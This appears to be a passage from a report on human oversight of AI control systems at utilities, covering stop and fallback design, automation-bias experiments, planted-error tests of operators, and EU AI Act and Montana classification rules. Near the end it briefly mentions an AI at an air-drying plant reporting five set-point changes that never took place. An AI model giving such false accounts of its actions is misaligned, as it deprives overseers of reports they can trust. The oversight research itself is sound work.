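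*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interruption, in which a user pauses or stops an agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes direct control. The paper says that either one works only if the designers have decided what happens to actions already in progress. The system might abort at once, finish the current step or undo what it has done. In the hospital example, finishing the second step is probably right if the plan was sound and the operator stopped it by accident. If the second line is faulty, it is better to close the first breaker again. The assessor should work out what "stop" does at each step of every sequence and try it on test equipment.

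### Rehearsing life without the AI

A stop button should switch the system to a fallback mode. At the tank, this is the old controller with its fixed target of 3 metres. The company needs to show that the fallback works with the people and information the company would have at the time.

Someone on every shift must be able to stop the AI without asking permission and reach the controls within the time budget. Bye argues that a company that wants human oversight has to design that role in from the start, and asks whether people who have only monitored for a long time will still be able to intervene. A list of trained staff is therefore weak evidence that they can intervene unless it also shows when each person last ran the plant without the AI.

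The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the AI: a level reading from a separate gauge, the valve's true position, the last commands that reached it, and a safe set of starting values on paper or in the local controller. Bridges recommends a troubleshooting guide for each response, covering the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to bypass the problem. But operators often won't have time to read it, so they have to practise until the response is automatic.

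Bridges suggests that this may take one drill per operator per alarm each year. The drills also supply evidence, but a company needs about 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a response fails less than one time in ten. Ten operators doing one drill each a year would take about three years to reach that number. Bridges also accepts other evidence, including expert judgement, though he ranks data from the site itself as the strongest. Drills that everybody expects will make the response look faster than it is, so some should be unannounced and at night.

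The drills should also last long enough to include the morning peak. A successful test of the fallback from midnight to two doesn't show whether it can cope between seven and nine, when heavy demand can lower the level by 2 metres even with the valve fully open. If the old controller has held the tank at 3 metres overnight, that drop leaves 1 metre of water at nine.

But if the AI has let the level drop to 2 metres by the time the operator switches it off at seven, the tank runs dry even though the old controller works perfectly. The AI's limits should therefore include a minimum level for each hour of the day, high enough that the old controller can take over at any moment and get through the next peak.

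## Measuring whether operators really judge the AI's output

Operators who have enough time to stop an AI system may still approve everything it recommends. Suppose the utility has replaced its two-minute countdown with an "approve" button, and the first month's log shows that operators approved 996 of 1,000 recommendations. The log would look the same whether the recommendations were very good or the operators had stopped reading them.

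Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an operator approves an AI's switching plan that overloads a neighbouring line. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when an operator overlooks an overheating transformer because the AI raised no alarm. The approval log does not record this second error, because there was nothing to approve.

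### Pilots and students

Some of the first evidence came from aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to highly automated aircraft fly scenarios that gave them opportunities to make both kinds of error. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. An operator's sincere statement that "I checked the line loading first" is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

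*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed numbers from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka's team told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

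The flights contained 100 events. The aid was correct on 88, silent on six and wrong on six. On the six events where the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On the six where it was wrong, students with the aid followed its instruction an average of 3.92 times (65%). Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

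Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. Taking the aid away would have made the results worse if every event mattered equally, but at a utility a single wrong switching plan could do more harm than many slow responses.

The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, although those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. Bye distinguishes trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Neither is a measure of whether the user checks the system's output, so a survey of how much operators trust their AI can't replace a test of what they do.

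### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated plant

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task closer to control-room work. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept the air in a space capsule within limits. When a valve jammed or leaked, or a sensor failed, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

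One group of 14 students worked without help. Three other groups of 14 had an aid that named the fault. For one group the aid did only that, for another it also listed the actions to take, and for the last it carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The experimenters warned all three aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

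With the aid, correct diagnoses at first rose from between 81% and 86% to nearly 100%, while the students without it reached about 91%. Then, after 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted its diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Records of mouse clicks showed that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error spent noticeably longer once the readings contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

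Their second experiment, with 88 students, tested this idea. The simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted it. Six of these had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of the five couldn't report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

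An owner may plan to use software logs to show that operators open the right screens before they approve. These logs can prove that an operator didn't check, but proving that an operator did check also requires evidence that the operator understood what was on the screen.

Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults. For the hardest faults, which they could confirm only by also adjusting the system and watching the result, they completed 91% of the necessary steps. Students whose aid carried out the repairs skipped the most steps, mainly the adjustments. If operators have to phone a substation to confirm a breaker's position, the utility should check whether they still do.

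The evidence is mixed on whether advice about what to do is more dangerous than advice about what is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Wrong advice from either of two aids made the pilots perform worse, but the aid that recommended a response did more damage than the one that only identified where the ice was. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, 43% of students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it also listed actions, and 36% when it also carried them out. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

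### Do licensed operators behave the same way?

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2014 analysis in which several of the same researchers combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and less awareness of what the system was doing. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They concede that few of the experiments involved real operators in complex workplaces.

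Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator, with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the effect predicts. The expected differences in workload and in handling failures didn't appear. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

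Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures helping the crew kept working, and a working aid would be expected to help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what crews do when the aid itself recommends a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that awareness had been measured by asking which readings were important rather than what their values were. They added that operators did rate themselves as feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

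The point about the valve matters most to an assessor, because automation bias concerns errors in the advice. The simulator results are still reassuring about a different risk, because they show no sign that working automation made these crews worse at handling plant faults. Other nuclear research has produced different results even on awareness. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload but lowered their awareness of the situation.

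Operators can also rely on an AI too little. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe simulator experiments they ran for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with people who had never run a reactor. In one experiment, participants used highly reliable automated procedures but gave them trust ratings in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84. Watkins and colleagues concluded that participants generally trusted the automation too little, and warned that this can lead to unnecessary manual interventions.

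That conclusion rests on a questionnaire, and Skitka's students show that people can underrate an aid and follow it anyway. Still, an operator who rejects a sound switching plan may leave a line overloaded, so a fair test has to count the sound recommendations that operators reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The experiments tested several ways to reduce these errors. The most obvious ones did little.

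| Remedy | Who took part | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the aid fail once beforehand | 88 engineering students (Manzey and colleagues) | 5% followed a later wrong diagnosis, against 20% without this experience |
| Training that explains both kinds of error | 144 students (Skitka) | 2.59 wrong instructions followed out of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training |
| Training that they must check every instruction | The same 144 students | 3.31 out of 6; Skitka counts this as no effect |
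| The word "Verify" beside each instruction | The same 144 students | No effect |
| A second person in the crew | The same 144 students | No effect |
| Making people accountable for their performance | Pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | No significant effect on performance |

Seeing the aid fail had the largest effect. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. In the longer sessions, the students' stated trust dropped after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still checked 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for the others. Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.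 The sessions lasted about two hours at most, so they can't show whether one bad experience would still make an operator careful a year later.

Skitka's second experiment had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the share of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, to 43%. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. The result for pairs should worry any owner who relies on a second person to sign off. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the second also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a second operator in a control room would have other duties.

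Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may be because careful people are more inclined both to check and to feel responsible. Naming the operator as the responsible person in a policy may therefore determine who is blamed without changing how anyone works.

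Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can lead people to misdiagnose the problem and so choose the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. For example, an instruction to look at the nitrogen flow would not have helped the students who had already looked at it without seeing what it showed. It might help more if the screen showed the reading that the AI's diagnosis implies next to the actual one, so that the operator saw the mismatch directly.

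Bye distinguishes explaining how a system works inside, which is probably out of reach for much of AI, from explaining why it reached a particular conclusion, which may be achievable. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) covers three nuclear simulator studies with licensed crews. The first two made the activity of ordinary automation, such as interlocks and controllers, more visible. An interlock follows a known rule, so a display can show exactly why it acted. A language model's stated reasons, however, may be fluent but wrong, which could make a bad plan more convincing. An owner who relies on explanations should test them on wrong recommendations as well as sound ones.

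Operators could also record their own decision before they see the AI's. They would then have to look at the readings themselves, and any disagreement would be visible. At the utility, the operator could mark which line to relieve before the screen shows the AI's plan. This would also give the assessor better data, because agreement between two separate decisions is stronger evidence of the operator's judgment than a press of "approve". The method takes longer, though, and wouldn't suit decisions that have to be made within seconds.

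### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Return to the utility's 1,000 recommendations a month, and suppose that 3% of them, or 30, are wrong. Four very different operators could produce these logs:

| Operator | Sound plans approved, of 970 | Wrong plans approved, of 30 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every plan correctly | 970 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches 15% of the wrong plans | 970 | About 25 | 99.6% |
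| Approves everything | 970 | 30 | 100% |
| Rejects 30 plans at random | About 941 | About 29 | 97% |

An operator with perfect judgement and one who accepts everything have acceptance rates only three percentage points apart. The first and last operators have the same acceptance rate, although one catches every error and the other catches about one a month by luck. A manager who set a 97% acceptance target to encourage critical thinking could end up with either kind of operator.

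Agreeing with a reliable system is also reasonable. Suppose the utility's operators, working alone, would choose a sound plan 91% of the time, about as often as the unaided students did in the life-support experiment. An operator who always kept their own first choice would make nine mistakes in 100 decisions, while one who always agreed with the AI would make three. A person can improve on the AI only by noticing the cases where it is wrong.

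Checking all 1,000 recommendations at 90 seconds each takes 25 hours a month. If the operators caught all 30 errors, they would spend 50 minutes on each one, which is worthwhile if an error could black out a town. If the AI improved until only one recommendation in 1,000 was wrong, they would spend the same 25 hours to catch a single error. At some point the owner may sensibly decide that operators shouldn't check every recommendation. The owner then has to stop counting operators' approval as a safeguard and rely on other protection, such as fixed limits on what the AI can command.

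A catch rate calculated from the AI's known mistakes tends to be too high, because the known mistakes are mostly the ones operators caught. Suppose the AI produces 30 wrong plans in a month. Operators catch 5, and 2 others come to light because a line trips. The records then show 7 errors, 5 of which operators stopped, so the catch rate appears to be 71% when it is actually 17%.

### Planting wrong recommendations

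A better test is to put operators in a simulator, plant recommendations that the assessor knows to be wrong, and count how many they catch. Watkins and colleagues built such a test into an experiment with 31 novices. Each scenario had 45 steps, and the automation gave a wrong evaluation on six of them. The participants had to endorse or override every evaluation. Some steps asked whether a proposed rate of power change was within the limit of 50 megawatts a minute, which is a question with a definite right answer.

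The utility's planted plans need the same clarity. One might open the breaker that carries the hospital's only remaining supply, another might relieve one line by overloading its neighbour, and a third might depend on a breaker that is out for maintenance. Before the test, engineers who won't take part should agree that each plan is wrong and that the operator's screens show enough to tell, so that operators don't have to guess.

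Suppose the operators catch 3 of 20 planted errors, or 15%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 3% to 38%. At those rates, the operators would let through between 19 and 29 of the 30 wrong plans a month, with a best estimate of about 25. Catching 30 of 200 planted errors would narrow the interval to between about 10% and 21%.

An owner should claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a person's ability to overrule the AI, and that claim requires operators to stop nine wrong plans in ten. The operators caught 3 of the 20 planted errors, and the top of the interval is 38%, so even this small test rules the claim out. Catching all 20 would not have been enough to support it, because the interval would still reach down to 83% and the owner would need to plant more errors.

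These intervals are calculated as if the 20 results were independent, which they are not if the same few people produce them. Of Skitka's students, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all six. If one operator in the control room catches every error and four catch none, the average catch rate is 20%, but the rate on most shifts is zero. The assessor should therefore report results by operator as well as in total, and spread the planted errors over as many people as possible.

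Three additions make the result much easier to interpret:

- Some operators should handle the same situations without the AI. If they choose harmful plans just as often, the cause is poor displays or training rather than automation bias. In the life-support experiment, it was the 13 correct diagnoses out of 14 in the unaided group that showed the aid had caused the errors.
- The test should record how many sound plans the operators reject. An operator who rejects 15% of the wrong plans and 15% of the sound ones isn't telling them apart.
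- Some faults should produce no recommendation or alarm from the AI at all. These test for errors of omission, which matter most if the AI filters alarms.

The assessor should also find out why operators miss an error. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a way to score how grid operators look for information. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to use it in its simulated control room. Researchers record the sequence of displays an operator opens after an event, such as a generator trip, and compare that sequence with the best one.

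Suppose the best sequence of displays is alarms, generation, network diagram, voltage, and power flow. An operator opens alarms, network diagram, generation, power flow, and weather. Four displays match, one is unnecessary and one is missing, so the content score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. The order score is 75%, because at most three of the four matching displays are in the right order relative to each other.

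A low score suggests that the operator doesn't know where to look. A high score combined with a missed error suggests that the operator looked at the right information but didn't take it in. The assessor can check this by freezing the simulator and asking what the displays showed, as Manzey and colleagues did. In earlier training sessions with four utilities, Fallon's team similarly asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected next, and the trainer scored their answers from 1 to 5.

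### What makes these tests misleading

Errors are rarer in real work than in most tests. At the utility's error rate of 3%, a test with 20 planted errors needs about 667 recommendations, or nearly 17 hours of checking at 90 seconds each. Ten operators could split this into 100-minute sessions, each with about 67 recommendations and two planted errors. If the assessor saves time by making half the recommendations wrong, operators will soon notice and check everything, and the measured catch rate will be far higher than in normal work.

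An operator who catches the first planted error, or sees its consequences in the simulator, is likely to check more carefully from then on, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' study did. The assessor should therefore report the results for each operator's first planted error separately. They are the best guide to normal behaviour, although ten operators provide only ten such results. The later errors are still useful as training.

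Operators who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual. Manzey and colleagues told all the students in their second experiment to expect five half-hour blocks, even though some sessions ended after one, so that nobody could guess when the last fault was coming. A utility could plant errors in the AI's output during routine simulator training that covers other subjects, and tell staff in general terms that it sometimes does this. Hiding the practice altogether would be a mistake, because operators who discovered it might reasonably start to doubt real recommendations.

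Bye goes further and suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random order during their work, so that they have to stay active. This would test people under real fatigue and distractions. On a live grid, however, any bad plan an operator approved would have to be blocked before it reached the breakers, and the block might fail. Operators would also spend time on false problems, perhaps during a real emergency. The simulator is the better place for such tests until somebody shows that they can be done safely on a live grid.

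Much of the evidence comes from students, who may judge the AI's output more or less carefully than professionals do. Experienced operators know the plant better and have more to lose, but they have also watched the AI be right for months, while the students had at most a few hours with it. In the life-support experiments, seeing 20 correct diagnoses before the failure instead of 5 made no significant difference, but an operator would see far more than 20 in a year of night shifts. Earlier work at the NRC's test facility found that novices and operators reported similar workload on simple, rule-based tasks, but Watkins and colleagues point out that nobody there had made the same comparison for trust. An owner can avoid this uncertainty by testing its own operators.

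Assessors can plant only the errors they think of, and this is the hardest limitation to overcome. Before Joo and Kim's trial at the air-drying plant, few people would have thought to plant a report of five set-point changes that never took place. An AI's real errors may also cluster in conditions the simulator doesn't reproduce well, such as a storm that has knocked out some of the sensors. The best source of planted errors is therefore the AI's own record: plans that engineers found to be wrong in trials, recommendations that operators rejected for good reason, and failures reported by other users of the same product.

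## What the new AI laws count as control

The new AI laws use their own tests to decide which duties apply to an AI system, so an owner who knows how much control a system has may still not know which duties apply. These tests don't follow the distinction between advice and autonomous control. Under the European Commission's reading of the EU's AI Act, software that translates between a control centre and drivers can be subject to heavier duties than software that sets the level of a water tank unattended overnight.

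### Protecting infrastructure and running it

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies most of its detailed requirements to "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of electricity, gas, heating or water. The marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to any supplier that sells into the EU, wherever it is based. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must classify the system before selling it.

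The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission understands point 2. The guidelines will not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, points out that national authorities will start from them, so a supplier who departs from them needs written reasons on file. Comments closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

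The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) counts three conditions in the draft, all of which an AI system must meet to be high-risk under point 2:

1. Its provider intends it for use as a safety component.
2. That use concerns the management and operation of infrastructure in one of the listed sectors.
3. Its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

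Under the third condition, the same product can be high-risk at one utility and not at the next. A small town's water company may never receive the designation. The condition also makes it hard for suppliers to meet their duty to classify a product before sale, because they may not know who has been designated. The European Commission says that critical entities can keep their status confidential and require compliance in the purchase contract. A designated owner should include that requirement, since a supplier that doesn't know about the designation can't be expected to raise the matter.

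The listed sectors leave gaps too. Point 2 doesn't mention factories or freight terminals, and the draft leaves out oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations. AI in some of these places can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a rail system or an aircraft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

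Most disputes will probably be about the first condition. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, against risks of physical harm to people or damage to property. The European Commission lists six functions that qualify. The water tank examples do not come from the draft.

| Safety function | The Commission's example | What it could be at the water tank |
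|---|---|---|
| Detect dangerous situations | Spotting abnormal behaviour in operations | A model notices that the level is rising faster than the measured flows can explain |
| Detect the need for maintenance or inspection | Finding worn parts | A model finds that the float switch has begun to stick |
| Prevent harm | Stopping operations from starting after abnormal behaviour | A model keeps the inlet shut while the gauge is faulty |
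| Control or limit harm | Adjusting how the infrastructure behaves | A model slows the inflow as the water nears the rim |
| Mitigate the consequences | Triggering a safe stop | A model shuts off the pumps when water reaches the street |
| Control or supervise another safety system | Watching that system through sensors in real time | A model checks that the float switch has closed its valve |

AI that only supports, informs, organises or optimises doesn't qualify as a safety component, and neither does AI used solely for cybersecurity. The classification therefore depends on whether the AI protects the infrastructure rather than whether it runs it. The tank's optimiser has autonomous control, since it changes the set point at night with nobody in the control room, but its supplier built it to save electricity, so on the Commission's reading it isn't a safety component. A model that monitors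 the tank through a camera and shuts the inlet just before an overflow would be one, even if it acted only once in ten years.

### Neighbouring examples on opposite sides

The draft gives examples inside and outside the high-risk category, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help service, repeats them. Some of the examples are hard to reconcile with one another.

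| AI system | Does equipment change if nobody acts? | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing anything | No | No |
| Translates in real time between a control centre and drivers | No | Yes |
| Serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Only if other software reads it | Yes |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Possibly, through dispatch | No |
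| Spots anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | No | Yes |
| Spots anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | No |

The traffic lights come closest to a case where running and protecting are the same thing. Lights that turn green in two crossing directions cause collisions, so the system that sets them also keeps vehicles apart. The flow analysis is excluded partly because it doesn't trigger changes in traffic management. In the draft, a connection to the equipment is therefore relevant as evidence that the protection is direct.

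Imbalance forecasts estimate how far supply and demand on a grid will differ. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead grid staff and market players, lead to poor dispatch (the choice of which power stations run), affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still excludes the forecasting system "due to lack of a direct link" between the system and the harm. An assessor who traced the same forecast into dispatch software that loads it automatically would record a route to the equipment that involves no human action. Both conclusions would be right, but neither is evidence for the other, because the Commission is judging how directly the system is linked to the harm and the assessor is judging whether a person acts between the forecast and the equipment.

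The two anomaly detectors are harder to tell apart. The one inside the category supports decisions about critical functions while the grid is running, whereas the draft first describes the one outside as a basis for future improvements to grid operation. But the draft then also excludes a system that detects anomalies "when operating electricity grids so that they are checked by the human operator", because it merely enriches the operator's decision. That description fits the first detector as well. A supplier can't classify such a tool from the examples alone, and would do better to write down which decisions use its output and what happens if it raises no alert.

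The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also gives too little weight to missed warnings, which are the dangerous error if operators have come to rely on the tool. The Commission observes that a wrong warning creates no outage, which is true of false alarms. But experiments on automation bias found that people with an aid miss far more of the events the aid fails to flag than people without one.

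The draft also draws opposite conclusions from the fact that a system can function without an AI tool. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function", as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX. The draft counts an AI that recognises overweight loads on weak bridges as a safety component, and the Commission notes that the AI, like an emergency button, isn't needed to manage the bridge. But the draft does not count a tool that predicts road maintenance, partly because the system "can function without it".

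The best way to reconcile these is to ask what else would prevent the harm. The European Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup directly protects the infrastructure. The maintenance tool is one precaution among several, and a similar tool for gas pipelines is outside the category because independent safety systems keep working. On the bridge, a missed truck could lead to a collapse. At the tank, a model that predicts overflows could be outside the category while the float switch works, but fall inside it once the company removes the switch to save on testing, even though the software hasn't changed.

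### A definition with a second half

The Commission's reading is narrower than the words of the Act. As amended in July 2026, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose "failure or malfunctioning" puts people or property in danger. Only the first part of this definition depends on the component's purpose. A tank optimiser that sets a target of 6 metres has malfunctioned, and if the resulting flood endangers people, the optimiser seems to fit the second part, whatever its supplier built it for.

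*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Day on the route for regulated products, presents the two halves of the definition as alternatives and calls the definition "expansive". For infrastructure, the draft guidelines allow only the six safety functions, which McCann FitzGerald calls a narrow gateway.

There is a good argument for the narrow reading. Point 2 covers systems *intended to be used as* safety components, and nobody intends an optimiser as a safety component merely because it can fail dangerously. Recital 55 supports this reading by referring to direct protection. The definition also refers to a component "of a product or of an AI system", and a town's water network is neither in any ordinary sense. However, recitals can't override the articles of an EU law, and a reading that ignores dangerous failures gives the second half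 of the definition no effect in the infrastructure sectors. A court could adopt either reading, and would probably rule on the question after an accident.

The July amendment did little to resolve this. The European Union justified it by saying the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. The amendment added a sentence under which a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The accompanying recital excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation. These changes clarify the first half of the definition but leave the second half in place.

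Because classification depends so much on intended purpose, a supplier might try to avoid the high-risk category by changing how it describes its system. The European Commission tries to prevent this in the general part of the draft. The intended purpose is determined from the instructions, sales material and technical documentation together, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the brochure promotes them. For example, a supplier that advertises its tank optimiser as "preventing costly overflows" weakens its case that the system falls outside the category.

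An owner who puts an ordinary AI system to a new use that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a designated water company removed its float switch and told staff to rely on the optimiser's own level limit, it could legally become the provider and have to document a model it didn't build.

### What a person in the loop changes

Adding an "approve" button doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission holds that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether the system falls under Annex III. Suppose a designated grid operator uses the line-switching AI to protect overloaded lines from damage. With a two-minute countdown, the system probably limits physical damage directly and is high-risk. Replacing the countdown with an approval step would turn its output into advice, but under this rule its classification would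 stay the same.

The examples don't quite follow the rule. Outage warnings fall outside the high-risk category partly because the system doesn't act by itself and leaves the operator to switch the loads. A supplier of the approval version could cite that example, while an authority could cite the anomaly detector that supports shutdown decisions. Since the rule is stated generally and the outage example depends on several facts, the cautious choice is to treat both versions as high-risk.

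Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), which exempts a system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III if it only does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
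- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching.

The Commission wants the four exempt categories read narrowly. Providing general background can count as preparation, but making a specific recommendation can't, so the line-switching AI isn't exempt. A supplier also can't split a product into exempt parts if their combined output shapes the decision, and the draft applies this rule to AI agents that work together. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than any of the four categories allows.

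In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when a preparatory output counts as a decision, in a case about credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A person who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their score. EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, but SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender often couldn't.

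The ruling concerns personal data and doesn't apply to valves or breakers. Its reasoning is still relevant to infrastructure, because the court considered how much the next party relied on the output, not only who formally took the last step. A utility whose operators approve almost every switching plan would have some trouble arguing that the AI only prepares the decision, unless it could show that they really check the plans.

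If a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The owner must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

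Awareness is a modest standard, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students only partly corrected it. A supplier could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, so an owner who wants to know whether oversight works has to measure it separately.

The stop requirement is closer to what an assessor would want because it includes the safe state, but its scope is a problem. It applies to the translation tool in the Commission's example, which moves nothing physical, but on the Commission's reading it doesn't apply to the tank's optimiser, which can empty or fill the tank overnight.

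### When the European duties begin

These duties do not yet apply to the systems in Annex III. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared that month and the rest were still in development.

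Systems already on the market can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if their design doesn't change significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which matters for water because public bodies often supply it. The amending regulation extends the exemption to every unit of the same type and model, so it depends on when the supplier first sold that model. A utility could buy an exempt system in 2029 if the supplier had sold an identical one early enough.

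Sources differ on what "early enough" means. The Commission's draft gives 2 August 2026, the date in the Act before the amendment, and McCann FitzGerald gives 2 December 2027. The later date fits the amendment's purpose better, but a supplier relying on it should check the amended Article 111(2). An owner should ask for the date of first sale in writing and a list of design changes since then.

### Montana: "controlled in whole or in part"

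The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), unlike the EU's law, uses the word "control". It mainly limits government, allowing state and local authorities to restrict the private use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. One section covers critical infrastructure facilities "controlled in whole or in part by a critical artificial intelligence system". Whoever deploys the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

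"In part" could apply very broadly. A dam where AI sets one gate of ten is controlled in part by AI, and so is the town's tank, if it counts as a critical facility. The section is narrowed by the requirement that the AI be "critical", meaning that it is designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision" or is a "substantial factor" in making one. The act doesn't define either of those phrases, or "controlled".

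Coverage then depends on what counts as a consequential decision. In ordinary English, opening a valve that can flood a street is consequential. But in Colorado's 2024 AI law, the phrase referred to decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the act would cover hardly any AI that runs a power station or a water works, because such systems make decisions about pressures and loads. The legislature can't have wanted a section on infrastructure that covers almost no infrastructure, so the ordinary meaning is more plausible. The act becomes part of Title 2, chapter 10 of the state's code, and that chapter's provisions apply to it, so an owner's lawyer should check the chapter for a definition before relying on either reading.

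A second uncertainty is whether the laws cover an AI that acts only after a person approves. Suppose operators at a Montana utility must press "approve" before the line-switching AI works the breakers. The AI is surely a "substantial factor" in the decision, since that phrase would add little if the legislature had meant to cover only systems that decide alone. It is less clear whether the AI also "controls" the facility in part, because nothing moves until a person acts. Writing the policy takes so little effort that the utility might as well assume the AI does.

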